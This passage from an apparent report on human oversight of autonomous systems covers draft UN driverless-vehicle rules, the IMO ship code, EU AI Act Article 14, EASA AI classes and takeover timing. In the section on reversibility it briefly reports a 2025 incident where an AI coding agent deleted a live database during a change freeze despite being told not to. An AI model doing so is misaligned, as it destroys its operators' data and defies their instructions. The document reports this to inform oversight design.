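Regulation 185 is still a draft, although many reports describe it as adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected start date as about a month after the June vote, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July sets a slower timetable. The parties to the agreement have six months to object, until about 30 January 2027. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day. Even once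 in force, it won't apply in a country that has objected or has given notice that it doesn't intend to apply it.

The June vote was enough for GTR 26, but the vote doesn't bind any manufacturer directly. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party to the 1998 agreement should then begin bringing all or part of the text into its national law. A party that decides it can't must tell the forum why in writing.

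Neither text permits driverless cars on any particular road. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the framework gives states a common basis for their own approvals but doesn't grant permission automatically. A manufacturer's cars could meet the technical rules and still not be allowed to drive themselves in a given country.

### What the manufacturer must declare

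*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that the manufacturer must describe its system's operating domain. The manufacturer chooses that domain, but the system must perform the entire dynamic driving task within it. This requirement fixes the allocation of functions far more firmly than J3016, which only names each allocation. Under these rules, a manufacturer cannot get approval for a system that steers and brakes but relies on a person to watch for cyclists.

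The rules also name some of the things that performing the task involves. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, lists several from the draft in its comments to the US regulator:

- obeying the traffic rules within the operating domain
- detecting and responding to relevant objects and events
- reacting properly to priority vehicles, such as ambulances
- avoiding collisions and unreasonable disruption to traffic
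- managing the edges of the operating domain safely

The regulation's list is useful because designers can forget a capability, and SACE has no separate check for that. A manufacturer that leaves ambulances off its own list will at least find them in the regulation. But each item is very general. "Reacting properly" to an ambulance might mean pulling over, speeding up to clear a junction or staying put, and the designers have to work out which is right in each case.

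Drafters had trouble deciding what the machine must respond to. In May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. According to the record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that an annex already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects under that definition, and the group put the proposal off to a later meeting.

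Besides the operating domain, the manufacturer has to document how each feature responds to failures, under an amendment to the GTR that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) dates to June 2026. The description can include fallback operation, redundancy, the use of different kinds of system, or the removal of automated functions. Another amendment in the same paper would require manufacturers to state the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they use.

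The manufacturer puts all this into a safety case for each feature, together with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must also run a safety management system, the organisation and procedures through which it controls safety, and must monitor the vehicles after it sells them. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the safety case is reviewed by an approval authority under Regulation 185 and by a designated assessor under the GTR.

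### How safe is safe enough?

The draft requires safety equivalent to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports accepts the idea but argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver isn't enough without objective criteria. Without a known way to measure equivalence, a manufacturer can't certify that it has met the standard and a regulator can't show that it hasn't. Sidley likewise notes that the draft sets no single numerical threshold.

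This was a deliberate choice. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained when presenting the rules in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. There is a reasonable case for this, because a fixed set of tests would cover only a tiny part of what happens on an urban street, and developers could tune their systems to pass it. It would also be hard to write one set that suited both a car-park shuttle and a motorway lorry.

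Consumer Reports still has the stronger argument on one point: without agreed criteria, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could then take its vehicle to the more lenient authority and rely on the other countries to recognise the approval. The risk is different in the United States, where manufacturers normally certify their own products. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case without independent review could become mere self-attestation.

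Guidance may narrow the differences. The drafters have prepared a document that puts explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text. Its subjects include operating domains, failures and user interactions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The forum expects to vote on it in March 2027, several weeks after Regulation 185 could take effect, so early applicants may have to work without an agreed version.

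### With and without a fallback user

The UN rules distinguish two kinds of feature instead of using the SAE levels. ADSF-1 features depend on a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must take over driving when the system signals, while ADSF-2 features don't need one. The division falls roughly where J3016 separates level 3 from level 4.

With an ADSF-1 feature, the system can respond to some problems by starting a handover to the fallback user, who doesn't have to supervise the feature while it drives but must remain available. If the handover fails, the system itself has to bring the vehicle to a minimum-risk condition (called a "mitigated risk condition" in the UN papers), such as a safe stop.

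The safety case for an ADSF-2 feature can't depend on anyone in the vehicle to drive, even if someone is in the driving seat and wants to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's proposal to correct a passage in the draft guidance that implied different standards for the two kinds of feature. In SAE's version, both must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules after leaving the operating domain.

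Drafters haven't fully worked out the differences between the two kinds of feature. In April 2026 they recommended deleting an explanation of how each kind reaches a minimum-risk condition, because the group had not fully explored the subject. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, they left it to the next phase of work rather than speculate.

The choice of feature changes how designers can handle a police officer's signal. The system must have some way to detect and respond to instructions such as "pull over" or "avoid this road". A British proposal for the guidance, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, would let an ADSF-1 system respond by handing control to the fallback user. A manufacturer could also use means outside the driving system, such as a remote operator, or let the officer drive the car. An empty taxi has no one on board to take over, so its designers have to choose one of the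 other means or build the car to recognise and follow the instruction itself, and each choice leads to a different definition of the car's capabilities.

### Gaps in the handover rules

By October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning organisation, were among those proposing changes to the handover rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposals. None is part of the adopted text, so they serve as a list of what a designer can't yet learn from the regulation.

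One proposed change concerns when the system may hand control to the user. The system has to judge whether the user is "suitably engaged", and the sponsors would base that judgment on whether the user is in a position to operate the controls, rather than on contact with the steering wheel. The user could look at several relevant areas, such as a mirror, instead of only one, and would also have to respond appropriately to the transfer of control. This last condition is probably the most valuable, because someone can rest a hand on the wheel and stare at the road without paying attention.

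The existing text also doesn't clearly define when a deactivation initiated by the system begins. If the car first warns the user to get ready, the handover could be timed from that warning or from the later request to take over. The sponsors propose that the early warning shouldn't count. Designers need a defined starting point before they can measure how long a handover takes or set a limit on it in a safety requirement.

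The sponsors also want the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the user takes over. If the vehicle started to respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. The transfer looks instantaneous on paper, but the system and the user would share control for a few seconds, and designers would have to divide responsibility between them during that time.

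The present wording on ADSF-2 features could suggest that the system must begin to hand over control whenever the user asks to drive. The proposed wording would let it begin only if it can assess that the user is available to take the role of driver. The system would not hand over to a passenger who has just woken up and presses the button in a panic. This seems right, but it gives the system authority to refuse a human intervention, and its designers need to justify every case in which it may do so.

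The British government raised the question of people outside the vehicle. Its paper sorts remote support into four kinds:

| Kind of support | What the remote person or centre does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until someone lifts the order |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles but doesn't drive them |
| Remote assistance | Gives the system information while it continues to drive |
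| Remote driving | Performs the driving task |

The paper proposes settling the definitions first. The group might then write requirements for what a vehicle should do when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. For now, a car that needs no fallback user on board may still need a person supporting it remotely, and the designers have to record that dependence in the capability definition themselves.

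Britain also compiled a list of drafting faults, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. The list includes undefined terms such as "area of operation" and a missing provision for reactivating a feature after a fault clears. Another British paper found requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Most new regulations have such faults, but they matter more in this one because manufacturers will write their capability definitions in its terms.

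Technological neutrality may also be difficult to maintain. Japan has asked the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may struggle to trace why one made a particular decision or to reproduce it. Regulations can treat an end-to-end system like any other if they cover only the vehicle's performance, but not if assessors need to know which part of the system provides a given capability, because there may be no such part.

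### Ships: functions, degrees and the master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also began with a scale. For a review of its conventions that it finished in 2021, it described four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers are on board.
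3. People elsewhere control the ship, and nobody is on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale combines where the people are with who makes the decisions. A cargo ship that avoids collisions by itself in mid-ocean, with engineers asleep below, doesn't fit any of the degrees well. The IMO partly allowed for this by accepting that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a voyage. But a degree describes the whole ship at a given moment, even though a ship performs many functions at once.

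The IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships, resolution MSC.595(111), has been in effect since 1 July 2026. It applies instead to individual functions, so designers can treat navigation as autonomous while a crew runs the engine room in the ordinary way. The code is much closer to a capability definition than the degrees or the SAE levels are, because designers have to begin by listing the functions.

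The code is less flexible about command. An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The code keeps the master responsible, so designers can automate the lookout, the steering and the engines, but they can't eliminate the master's role.

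The legal criticism is that this is hard to reconcile with the code's own definition of an autonomous ship. The IMO defines such a ship by its ability to operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. If the ship operates independently, a master ashore may have to answer for a collision caused by a decision the master neither made nor knew about. Maritime law usually judges masters by what they did or failed to do, and it isn't obvious what the master would have done wrong in this case.

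One possible reply is that a master has never had to make every decision to be responsible for a ship. A master asleep in the cabin remains in command while an officer keeps watch. The words "to a varying degree" also allow for a ship that is independent in one function and not in another. On this reading, the definition describes how the ship works, and the rule about the master determines who is responsible for it.

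The reply works only if the master has some real control. A sleeping master has given the officer standing orders, knows how the officer behaves and expects a call when something looks wrong. To give the master similar control over software, designers would have to provide limits that the master can set, alarms that reach the master in time, and a link that works far out at sea. Without them, the ship would have the mismatch between responsibility and authority that Pritchett and colleagues look for in cockpits. The rule about the master therefore creates requirements for the alarms and the radio link, even though it concerns a person.

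Shipowners can gain experience with the voluntary code before a mandatory one takes effect. Under the IMO's road map, its safety committee was to develop a framework for collecting that experience at its December 2026 session. Work on the mandatory code would start in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. An owner who orders a ship today may therefore have to meet different rules within a few years of delivery.

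### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers certain uses and certain regulated products. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The article requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

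Yet Article 14 does not set a level of automation. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context, and the provider decides which measures to build in and which to leave to the organisation that uses the system. For an insulin pump that fell under the Act, the article would not settle whether the wearer must approve a large dose, but it would require the designers to make sure that somebody could notice a wrong dose and stop the infusion. Because the wording is general, the designers and, later, the courts would have to decide whether a sleeping wearer counts as an effective overseer.

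A general rule about stop buttons is limited because stopping doesn't keep every system safe. A stopped insulin pump doesn't stay safe for long, and an aircraft may have no safe state to halt in until it lands. Designers therefore have to define the safe state for each capability before they can provide a way of reaching it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

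Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft and marine equipment. Their own sectoral laws govern them, and the Act requires the EU to take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The designers of a driverless taxi therefore can't rely on Article 14 alone when they write their requirements.

### European aviation's classes of AI

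EASA, the European aviation safety agency, classifies AI by the role people play. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, level 1 AI assists a human, level 2 AI teams with a human, and level 3 AI is advanced automation. Each level has two classes.

| Class | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person receives | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose between options | Decides and acts |
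| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Directs and monitors it, and can take over |
| 2B | Works jointly with the person and can renegotiate the division of work | Shares decisions and keeps the ability to take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Can't override it |

The first two classes follow the stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens quite closely, since one supports perception and analysis and the other supports decisions. The split within level 2 corresponds to the difference between a fixed and a dynamic allocation. A system in class 2B has to share its picture of the situation with the pilot and adjust to the pilot's goals, so its designers must show that the system and the pilot understand each other, which isn't required for a system that only follows a fixed list of tasks.

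J3016 has no equivalent of the last distinction. A level 4 car has the same level whether or not its passenger can override it. Under EASA's scheme, designers must decide whether to allow an override. A class 3B system might, for example, land the aircraft after the pilot has lost consciousness, when allowing an override could do more harm than good because someone might lean on the controls.

EASA uses the class to decide how much evidence a developer has to produce about how people and the AI interact. The class therefore affects the cost of the design, so developers have an incentive to claim a low class. The class doesn't describe the system's capability. A system that spots other aircraft and one that reads runway signs can both be in class 1A but have entirely different limits.

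### What remains for the designer

The instruments differ most in how far they restrict the division of work. For a given product, designers can copy the requirements that are already fixed from the middle column of the table below into the capability definition, and use the right-hand column as a list of decisions they still have to make.

| Instrument and status | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
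|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016; a vocabulary with no legal force of its own | The roles of the user and the feature at each level | The task, speed, operating domain and performance; any reliance on remote staff |
| UN Regulation 185; a draft until about 30 January 2027 | The system performs the whole driving task within its declared domain and can reach a minimum-risk condition; an authority reviews the safety case | The choice of domain, whether to have a fallback user, numerical targets, and details of the handover |
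| GTR 26; established in June 2026, but binding only through national law | Largely the same technical duties, with a designated assessor | The same design choices, and how far each country adopts it |
| IMO code; voluntary since 1 July 2026 | A human master remains responsible; the code applies function by function | Which functions to automate, where the master works, and what information and control the master needs |
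| EU AI Act, Article 14; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | Who oversees it, how quickly they must act, and which state is safe |
| EASA classification; guidance | The type of human involvement, including whether a person can override the AI | The task itself, its limits and the particular interventions a person makes |

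## Where must a person still be able to intervene?

Several of these instruments require a person to stay involved, but they leave most of the details to designers. Human intervention is any act by which a person approves, stops, corrects or takes over what a machine is doing. Designers have to decide what intervention each function needs, because the need varies within a single machine. Nobody needs to approve each turn the office delivery robot makes, but somebody has to free it when it gets stuck in a doorway, and anyone in the corridor may need to stop it.

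### Seven forms of intervention

Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's scale separate two of the forms. Level 5 is approval, where the system acts only if a person agrees, and level 6 is supervision with a veto, where it acts unless a person objects. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a framework for AI that writes, defends and tests software, and observes that most disputes about human oversight depend on which of these two arrangements people mean.

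A person who takes over on request, such as the fallback user of an ADSF-1 feature, can do something else until the machine signals. A supervisor's job is harder in one respect, because the machine may give no signal and the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided.

The difference between remote advice and remote control ("remote assistance" and "remote driving" in the British paper) matters most when the connection is slow. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 metres during a half-second delay, so a late steering command can cause a collision, while late advice to a stationary car usually just keeps it waiting.

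An emergency stop requires the least from the person who uses it, but stopping can be dangerous. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club points out in its assurance objectives for autonomous systems that a car stopped in a motorway lane or on a level crossing isn't safe (SCSC, 2022). The emergency stop also has to work when the rest of the machine fails. Ghanem argues that if an attacker has compromised every check inside the system, the only control that still works is a halt from outside it. For the office robot, this suggests a button that cuts power to the motors without going through the route-planning software.

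Correction afterwards means undoing or repairing what the machine has already done, so it depends on somebody noticing the error. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hospital insulin pump that wrongly reduces the infusion while a patient's blood sugar is rising. The error could be fatal if the patient has other health problems or no clinician notices the change.

The table sets out what each form requires of the person.

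| Form | Must see | Must know | Must have authority to | Must physically be able to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The proposed action and the evidence for it | The likely results of agreeing and of refusing | Refuse | Reply before the proposal is out of date |
| Supervision with a veto | What the machine is doing and what it will do next | How the machine normally behaves, and its limits | Interrupt without asking anyone | Stay alert and reach the control in time |
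| Takeover on request | The signal, the reason for it and the surroundings | How to do the task, and which parts of it are changing hands | Perform the task, with a licence if the law requires one | Get to the controls and use them |
| Remote advice | Enough of the scene to answer the machine's query | How the machine will use the answer | Recommend or permit a course of action | Communicate over a working link |
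| Remote control | The whole scene that the task requires, with little delay | How to do the task at a distance, and how long commands take to arrive | Perform the task | Use suitable controls over a fast, reliable link |
| Emergency stop | The danger | Where the control is and what it will stop | Stop the machine without permission | Reach and operate the control |
| Correction afterwards | A record of what the machine did | What the result should have been | Reverse the action or repair its effects | Act while a remedy is still possible |

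The designer has to provide much of what a person needs to intervene. SCSC distinguishes information that is always on display from information that a person has to request. A record that somebody checks the next morning can be available on request, but a supervisor with seconds to act can't search through menus. Alerts can also take attention away from other people. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a safety requirement that a pump's alarms must not unnecessarily distract intensive-care nurses from their other patients.

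Some people who intervene will never have used the machine before. According to the University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, developers have to consider third parties who merely share the machine's surroundings, and should identify what training people need. A visitor to the office won't have had any training, so the robot's stop button has to be obvious and simple.

### Is there enough time?

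A person can prevent harm only if there is enough time to do so. For each situation that might call for an intervention, designers can check whether

*T* > *t*(detect) + *t*(alert) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) + *t*(respond)

*T* is the time from when the problem first becomes detectable to when harm becomes unavoidable. It ends before the accident itself. For example, when a car is five metres from a wall at motorway speed, nobody can prevent the crash.

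The terms on the right are the times it takes to detect the problem, alert the person, regain an understanding of the situation, decide, act, and get a response from the machine. For someone already watching, the alert takes no time and understanding should take little. The machine's response time includes delays such as those in a radio link or the build-up of brake pressure. It excludes the braking itself because *T* ends at the last moment when braking would work.

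The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking at the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers, also describes a takeover as several overlapping intervals. Adding the full length of each step therefore gives a cautious estimate. The review defines takeover time as the time drivers take to resume control from a conditionally automated system, but notes that researchers use different names for the same interval. Designers who borrow a figure from an experiment have to check which steps it covers, because a time that ends when the driver touches the wheel may leave out most of the time the driver needs to understand the situation.

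The machine's designers control part of *T*, because the timing of the request determines how long the driver has. They can make the machine issue the request earlier, but only if it can detect the need for help earlier.

### A motorway example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A car drives itself along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) while its user reads. Its designers assume the user needs 10 seconds to take over. Its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle when it is 250 metres ahead.

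At a constant speed, the car would reach the obstacle in about 8.3 seconds. That is less than the assumed takeover time, so the machine must handle the obstacle itself.

The user has less time than this, because the car also needs room to stop. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 4 m/s², this is 900 ÷ 8, or about 113 metres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect. If braking is the only way to avoid the obstacle, it has to begin within about 4.6 seconds of detection. If an automatic system began braking after half a second, the car would travel 15 metres first and stop about 120 metres short of the obstacle.

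A driver who was already watching the road might also stop in time. If that driver needed two seconds to react, the car would stop in about 173 metres. Supervision therefore passes the test here, while takeover on request fails with the same car, road and obstacle. Supervision passes only if the driver is actually watching, which the calculation can't guarantee.

Now suppose the car's map shows an exit 2 km ahead, where the automated function ends. The car will reach it in about 67 seconds. A 10-second takeover uses up 300 metres, leaving the user about 1.7 km to change lanes and slow down. A person can take over for the exit, provided the car alerts them early enough and has a fallback if they do not respond.

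Designers can also use the test to set limits. For the reading user to deal with obstacles at 30 m/s, the sensors would have to detect them about 413 metres away. If designers kept the 250-metre sensors, they would have to reduce the speed. At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the car travels 200 metres during the takeover and 50 while braking, so it stops just as it reaches the obstacle, with no margin. The 10 seconds would also have to be a time that nearly every user could achieve, because many users would be slower than the average.

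Harm that develops slowly is easier to handle. If an insulin pump at home loses contact with its sensor and stops, the wearer may have far more time to respond than a driver would, even if they have to wake up and check their glucose before fixing the problem. The designers still have to show that the alarm will wake the wearer.

### Reversibility, severity and what the person knows

Passing the time test shows that a person could intervene. Designers then have to decide whether anyone should.

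Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because an error that can be undone is only a setback. In a 2025 incident he describes, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes, despite an instruction not to touch it. The company recovered the data from a snapshot, and the remedies included separating development data from live data and making changes easier to undo.

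Mistakes by physical machines are harder to undo, because reversing the action may not reverse its effect. If the office robot knocks someone over, driving back the way it came won't help that person. Designers therefore have to consider how badly a wrong action could hurt someone and whether the injury could be treated.

If an error would be mild and easy to repair, the machine can act and a person can correct it later. If an error would be severe and permanent, and there is time for an informed decision, it makes more sense for a person to approve the action first. This applies to a large insulin dose, but usually not to a short pause in the infusion.

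Human intervention is hard to preserve when an error would be severe and permanent and there is no time for a person to approve the action. Ghanem proposes making the human decision earlier. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", the range of actions that the machine may take at speed. The fixed limit on the home pump's automatic increases is one such envelope.

Under Ghanem's rule, the machine may not take an action that is outside the envelope and can't wait. This is sensible for software, where leaving something alone is often safe. But a car moving towards an obstacle at 30 m/s will hit it if it neither brakes nor steers. Its designers have to make the car handle the situation or keep it out of places where the situation could arise.

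Whether a person can improve the decision also depends on what they know. A passenger may realise that the man waving in the road is warning of an accident, because they have the understanding of the world that McDermid and colleagues find missing in machines. The wearer of a pump knows that she is about to go for a run. But if a remote operator sees only the machine's conclusion, it is unclear what their approval adds. Ghanem proposes that people form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The pump, for example, might show recent glucose readings before the proposed dose.

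SCSC gives an example from older, non-autonomous software of what can happen when a person knows better than the software but can't override it. An aircraft had landed, but its software prevented the crew from using the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway, and people died.

However, Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who doesn't understand what a machine is doing may override safe behaviour and make the situation worse. SCSC suggests looking for cases where an operator tries to make the machine violate its safety requirements. Designers could block those interventions and allow the rest, but the block is only reliable if the machine's information is. For example, a rule against using thrust reversers in the air is sound, but it becomes dangerous if the software can mistake an aircraft on the runway for one still in flight.

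### Interventions short of stopping

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need more choices than the two designers often provide, which are to let the machine continue or to stop it. He and Albrecht Schmidt had earlier defined an intervention as a user's action to change an automated process temporarily. A system has intervenability if its interface gives people the various ways of observing and acting that they need to intervene.

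His main example is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees a group of small children coming, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she could take the wheel and finish parking herself, tell the system to change direction further from the tree this time, or press a button each time she wants it to change direction. She could even stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors treat her as an obstacle. This would influence the car's sensing without changing how it decides, but a designer should give her a way to do it without using her body.

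Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, which depends mainly on how much the user has to plan.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process for a time or until the situation changes | Pauses parking while children pass |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while | Drives past a construction site |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, limits or rules | Makes the car turn back further from a tree |
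| 4 | Changes a setting to find out what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether it prevents a false alarm |
| 5 | Changes the machine's behaviour for a future period | Reduces automatic watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes | Delays several household appliances until the sun returns |

The lower levels suit a situation that is changing quickly. Level 4 needs more care in a safety-critical system, because people shouldn't wait for an accident to find out whether an alarm was necessary. Herrmann describes how the operator of an industrial pump can instead look up past cases in which the alarm was right and check whether it would still have sounded with the higher threshold.

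During an intervention, unlike an emergency stop, the automated system stays active in the background and can resume. Herrmann illustrates why this matters with automatic brakes on lorries. A car joining the motorway may pull in close ahead and trigger braking that the lorry driver doesn't want. Some drivers therefore switch the system off and sometimes forget to switch it back on. If a button suspended automatic braking for a short, preset time, the protection would return automatically and the driver would see that it had.

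Automatic resumption makes sense for the lorry because the suspended function protects people. But a timer could set the parking car moving again while a child was still behind it, so designers could require the driver to confirm that the way is clear first. Designers need to decide for each function whether it should resume by itself.

The interface has to show when an intervention begins and ends, and who controls what during it. Herrmann also wants the interface to be quick to reach, to make interventions easy to undo where possible, and to keep a record of them. If lorry drivers suspend the brakes at every motorway junction, the record will show that the system needs to change. He allows the system to end an intervention that is leading to danger, but this would need the same careful justification as any other refusal of human control.

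Herrmann derived his levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and didn't test them in experiments. He knows of individual examples, such as a heating system's party mode, but of no complete interface designed in this way. Testing one would be difficult, because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers can't easily reproduce in a laboratory. The parking example shows that useful options exist between stopping the car and leaving it alone, but not how many options a worried driver could choose between in two seconds.

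### Stating who is responsible

Once designers have chosen a form of intervention, they have to write it into the capability definition. Hawkins and colleagues say in an explanatory note that limits "should" be clear and responsibilities separate. In SACE, "shall" marks the required elements and notes only clarify them, so strictly speaking this is advice. But a safety argument that relies on a person is hard to assess without a description of what that person has to do.

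One of their examples shows how quickly the division can become complicated. A self-driving car that enters emergency roadworks might keep only its lane-keeping function and hand everything else to the driver. The driver then has to know that the car is still steering but that they must now control the speed and deal with any obstacles. Hawkins and colleagues warn that unclear authority can cause mode confusion, in which it is uncertain whether the person or the machine is in control.

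Responsibility may also pass back and forth many times. In another of the paper's examples, a ship navigates by itself where the channel is wide enough and hands control to the crew where it isn't. The ship may keep control too long in a narrow stretch, or give it up in a wide one when the crew isn't ready. A statement that "the crew takes over when necessary" would cover neither failure.

For the car in the motorway example, the statement might read as follows.

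| Situation | The car | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the motorway | Detects it and brakes | Has no duty to watch for it |
| Exit 2 km ahead | Asks the user to take over and keeps driving | Looks up, checks the road and takes the controls |
| Handover in progress | Keeps control until the user confirms the takeover | Confirms only when ready to drive |
| No response from the user | Carries out its fallback | Has no task on which safety depends |
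| User brakes without a request | Gives up control and shows that it has done so | Drives until the car has accepted control again |

The statement must also identify the person precisely. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a hospital insulin pump that loses its link to the patient's records might stop changing the infusion rate until the link returns or "a healthcare professional" acts. The designers and the hospital would have to settle which professional, how the pump alerts them and how soon they must arrive. Otherwise, each nurse on the ward may assume that a colleague has dealt with the pump.

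Designers can then judge whether each demand is reasonable. SCSC advises asking less of the general public than of selected, trained and certified staff, and considering how often people will have to repeat an action. In a later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), the working group (SASWG) expects developers to describe and justify how they interpret words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". It would make sense to treat "reasonable" the same way. For the motorway car, the designers would have to explain why an ordinary driver can take over within 10 seconds.

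### The dispute over nominal human roles

If the manufacturer of that car made the reading user responsible for obstacles, the change would prevent no collisions, because the calculation showed that the user can't react in time. After a collision, though, the manufacturer could point out that the user failed to brake. Such a role is nominal, and its main effect is to shift blame to someone who had no real chance of preventing the accident.

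Counting the user as a safeguard may increase the risk, because safety analysts may then decide that a car doesn't need a second sensor. SCSC rejects this reasoning, arguing that developers can't make a system safe by asking people to do unreasonable things. Ghanem similarly writes that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time for a decision "is not oversight", and that nobody should count the role as oversight.

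Fairness also matters. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who bear a risk are often not those who decide it is acceptable. For example, the engineers who design a car judge whether the risk is low enough, but its occupants and other road users may be injured. Giving the user a nominal role makes this worse, because the user then bears the blame as well as the physical risk.

The case for keeping a human role rests on accountability. Ghanem argues that people choose more carefully when they expect to have to justify their choices. He also draws on what Matthias called the responsibility gap, in which it becomes harder to hold any person fairly responsible for a learning system's behaviour as that behaviour comes to depend more on training than on the designer's decisions. If no one has to answer for a machine, people may not feel obliged to question whether its objectives were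 right or whether it should be running at all.

This is a good argument for having an accountable person, but it doesn't show that the person should be an operator with a few seconds to act. Ghanem separates three roles: operators approve or perform individual actions, supervisors watch the machine and can stop it, and an accountable owner sets the limits, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. He places accountability mainly with the owner, who should be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. Neither the argument nor this division of roles requires a person to approve every action.

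Ghanem developed the framework for software security and hasn't tested it. The owner of a fleet of cars could also end up with a role in name only, like the user who is reading. An executive who signs a safety case without understanding it, or who has no power to delay a launch, adds little beyond a signature. The same applies to employees lower down, and Herrmann expects many of them to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that decision.

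Even a weak human role can be useful. A user who is reading may happen to look up, see an obstacle before the sensors detect it, and brake. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the brake pedal, as long as they don't count on anyone using it when they calculate whether the car is safe.

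## Can people intervene as well as designs assume?

In the motorway example, the designers assumed that a user who was reading could take over within 10 seconds. Every human role in a capability definition depends on a similar assumption about how quickly people react, how long they can keep watching, or how much they understand when they take control. Researchers have tested many of these assumptions, and investigators have studied accidents that happened when they were wrong.

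### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge set out the main objection in 1983, writing about industrial plants in which computers control a continuous process, with some examples from cockpits. Under the leftover approach, operators in these plants had to check that the automatic controls worked and take over when they didn't. She argued that people can do both jobs well only if they regularly control the process themselves, which automation has stopped them from doing.

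Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the process may need unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average.

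Knowledge also fades without use, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, who had skills that later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act within seconds can't do that.

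Watching for faults is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth and concluded that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This overstates the result a little. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour but still caught most. Catching most faults may not be enough for a safety-critical function.

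Checking the computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If the computer works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person's judgement should prevail when it differs from the computer's decision.

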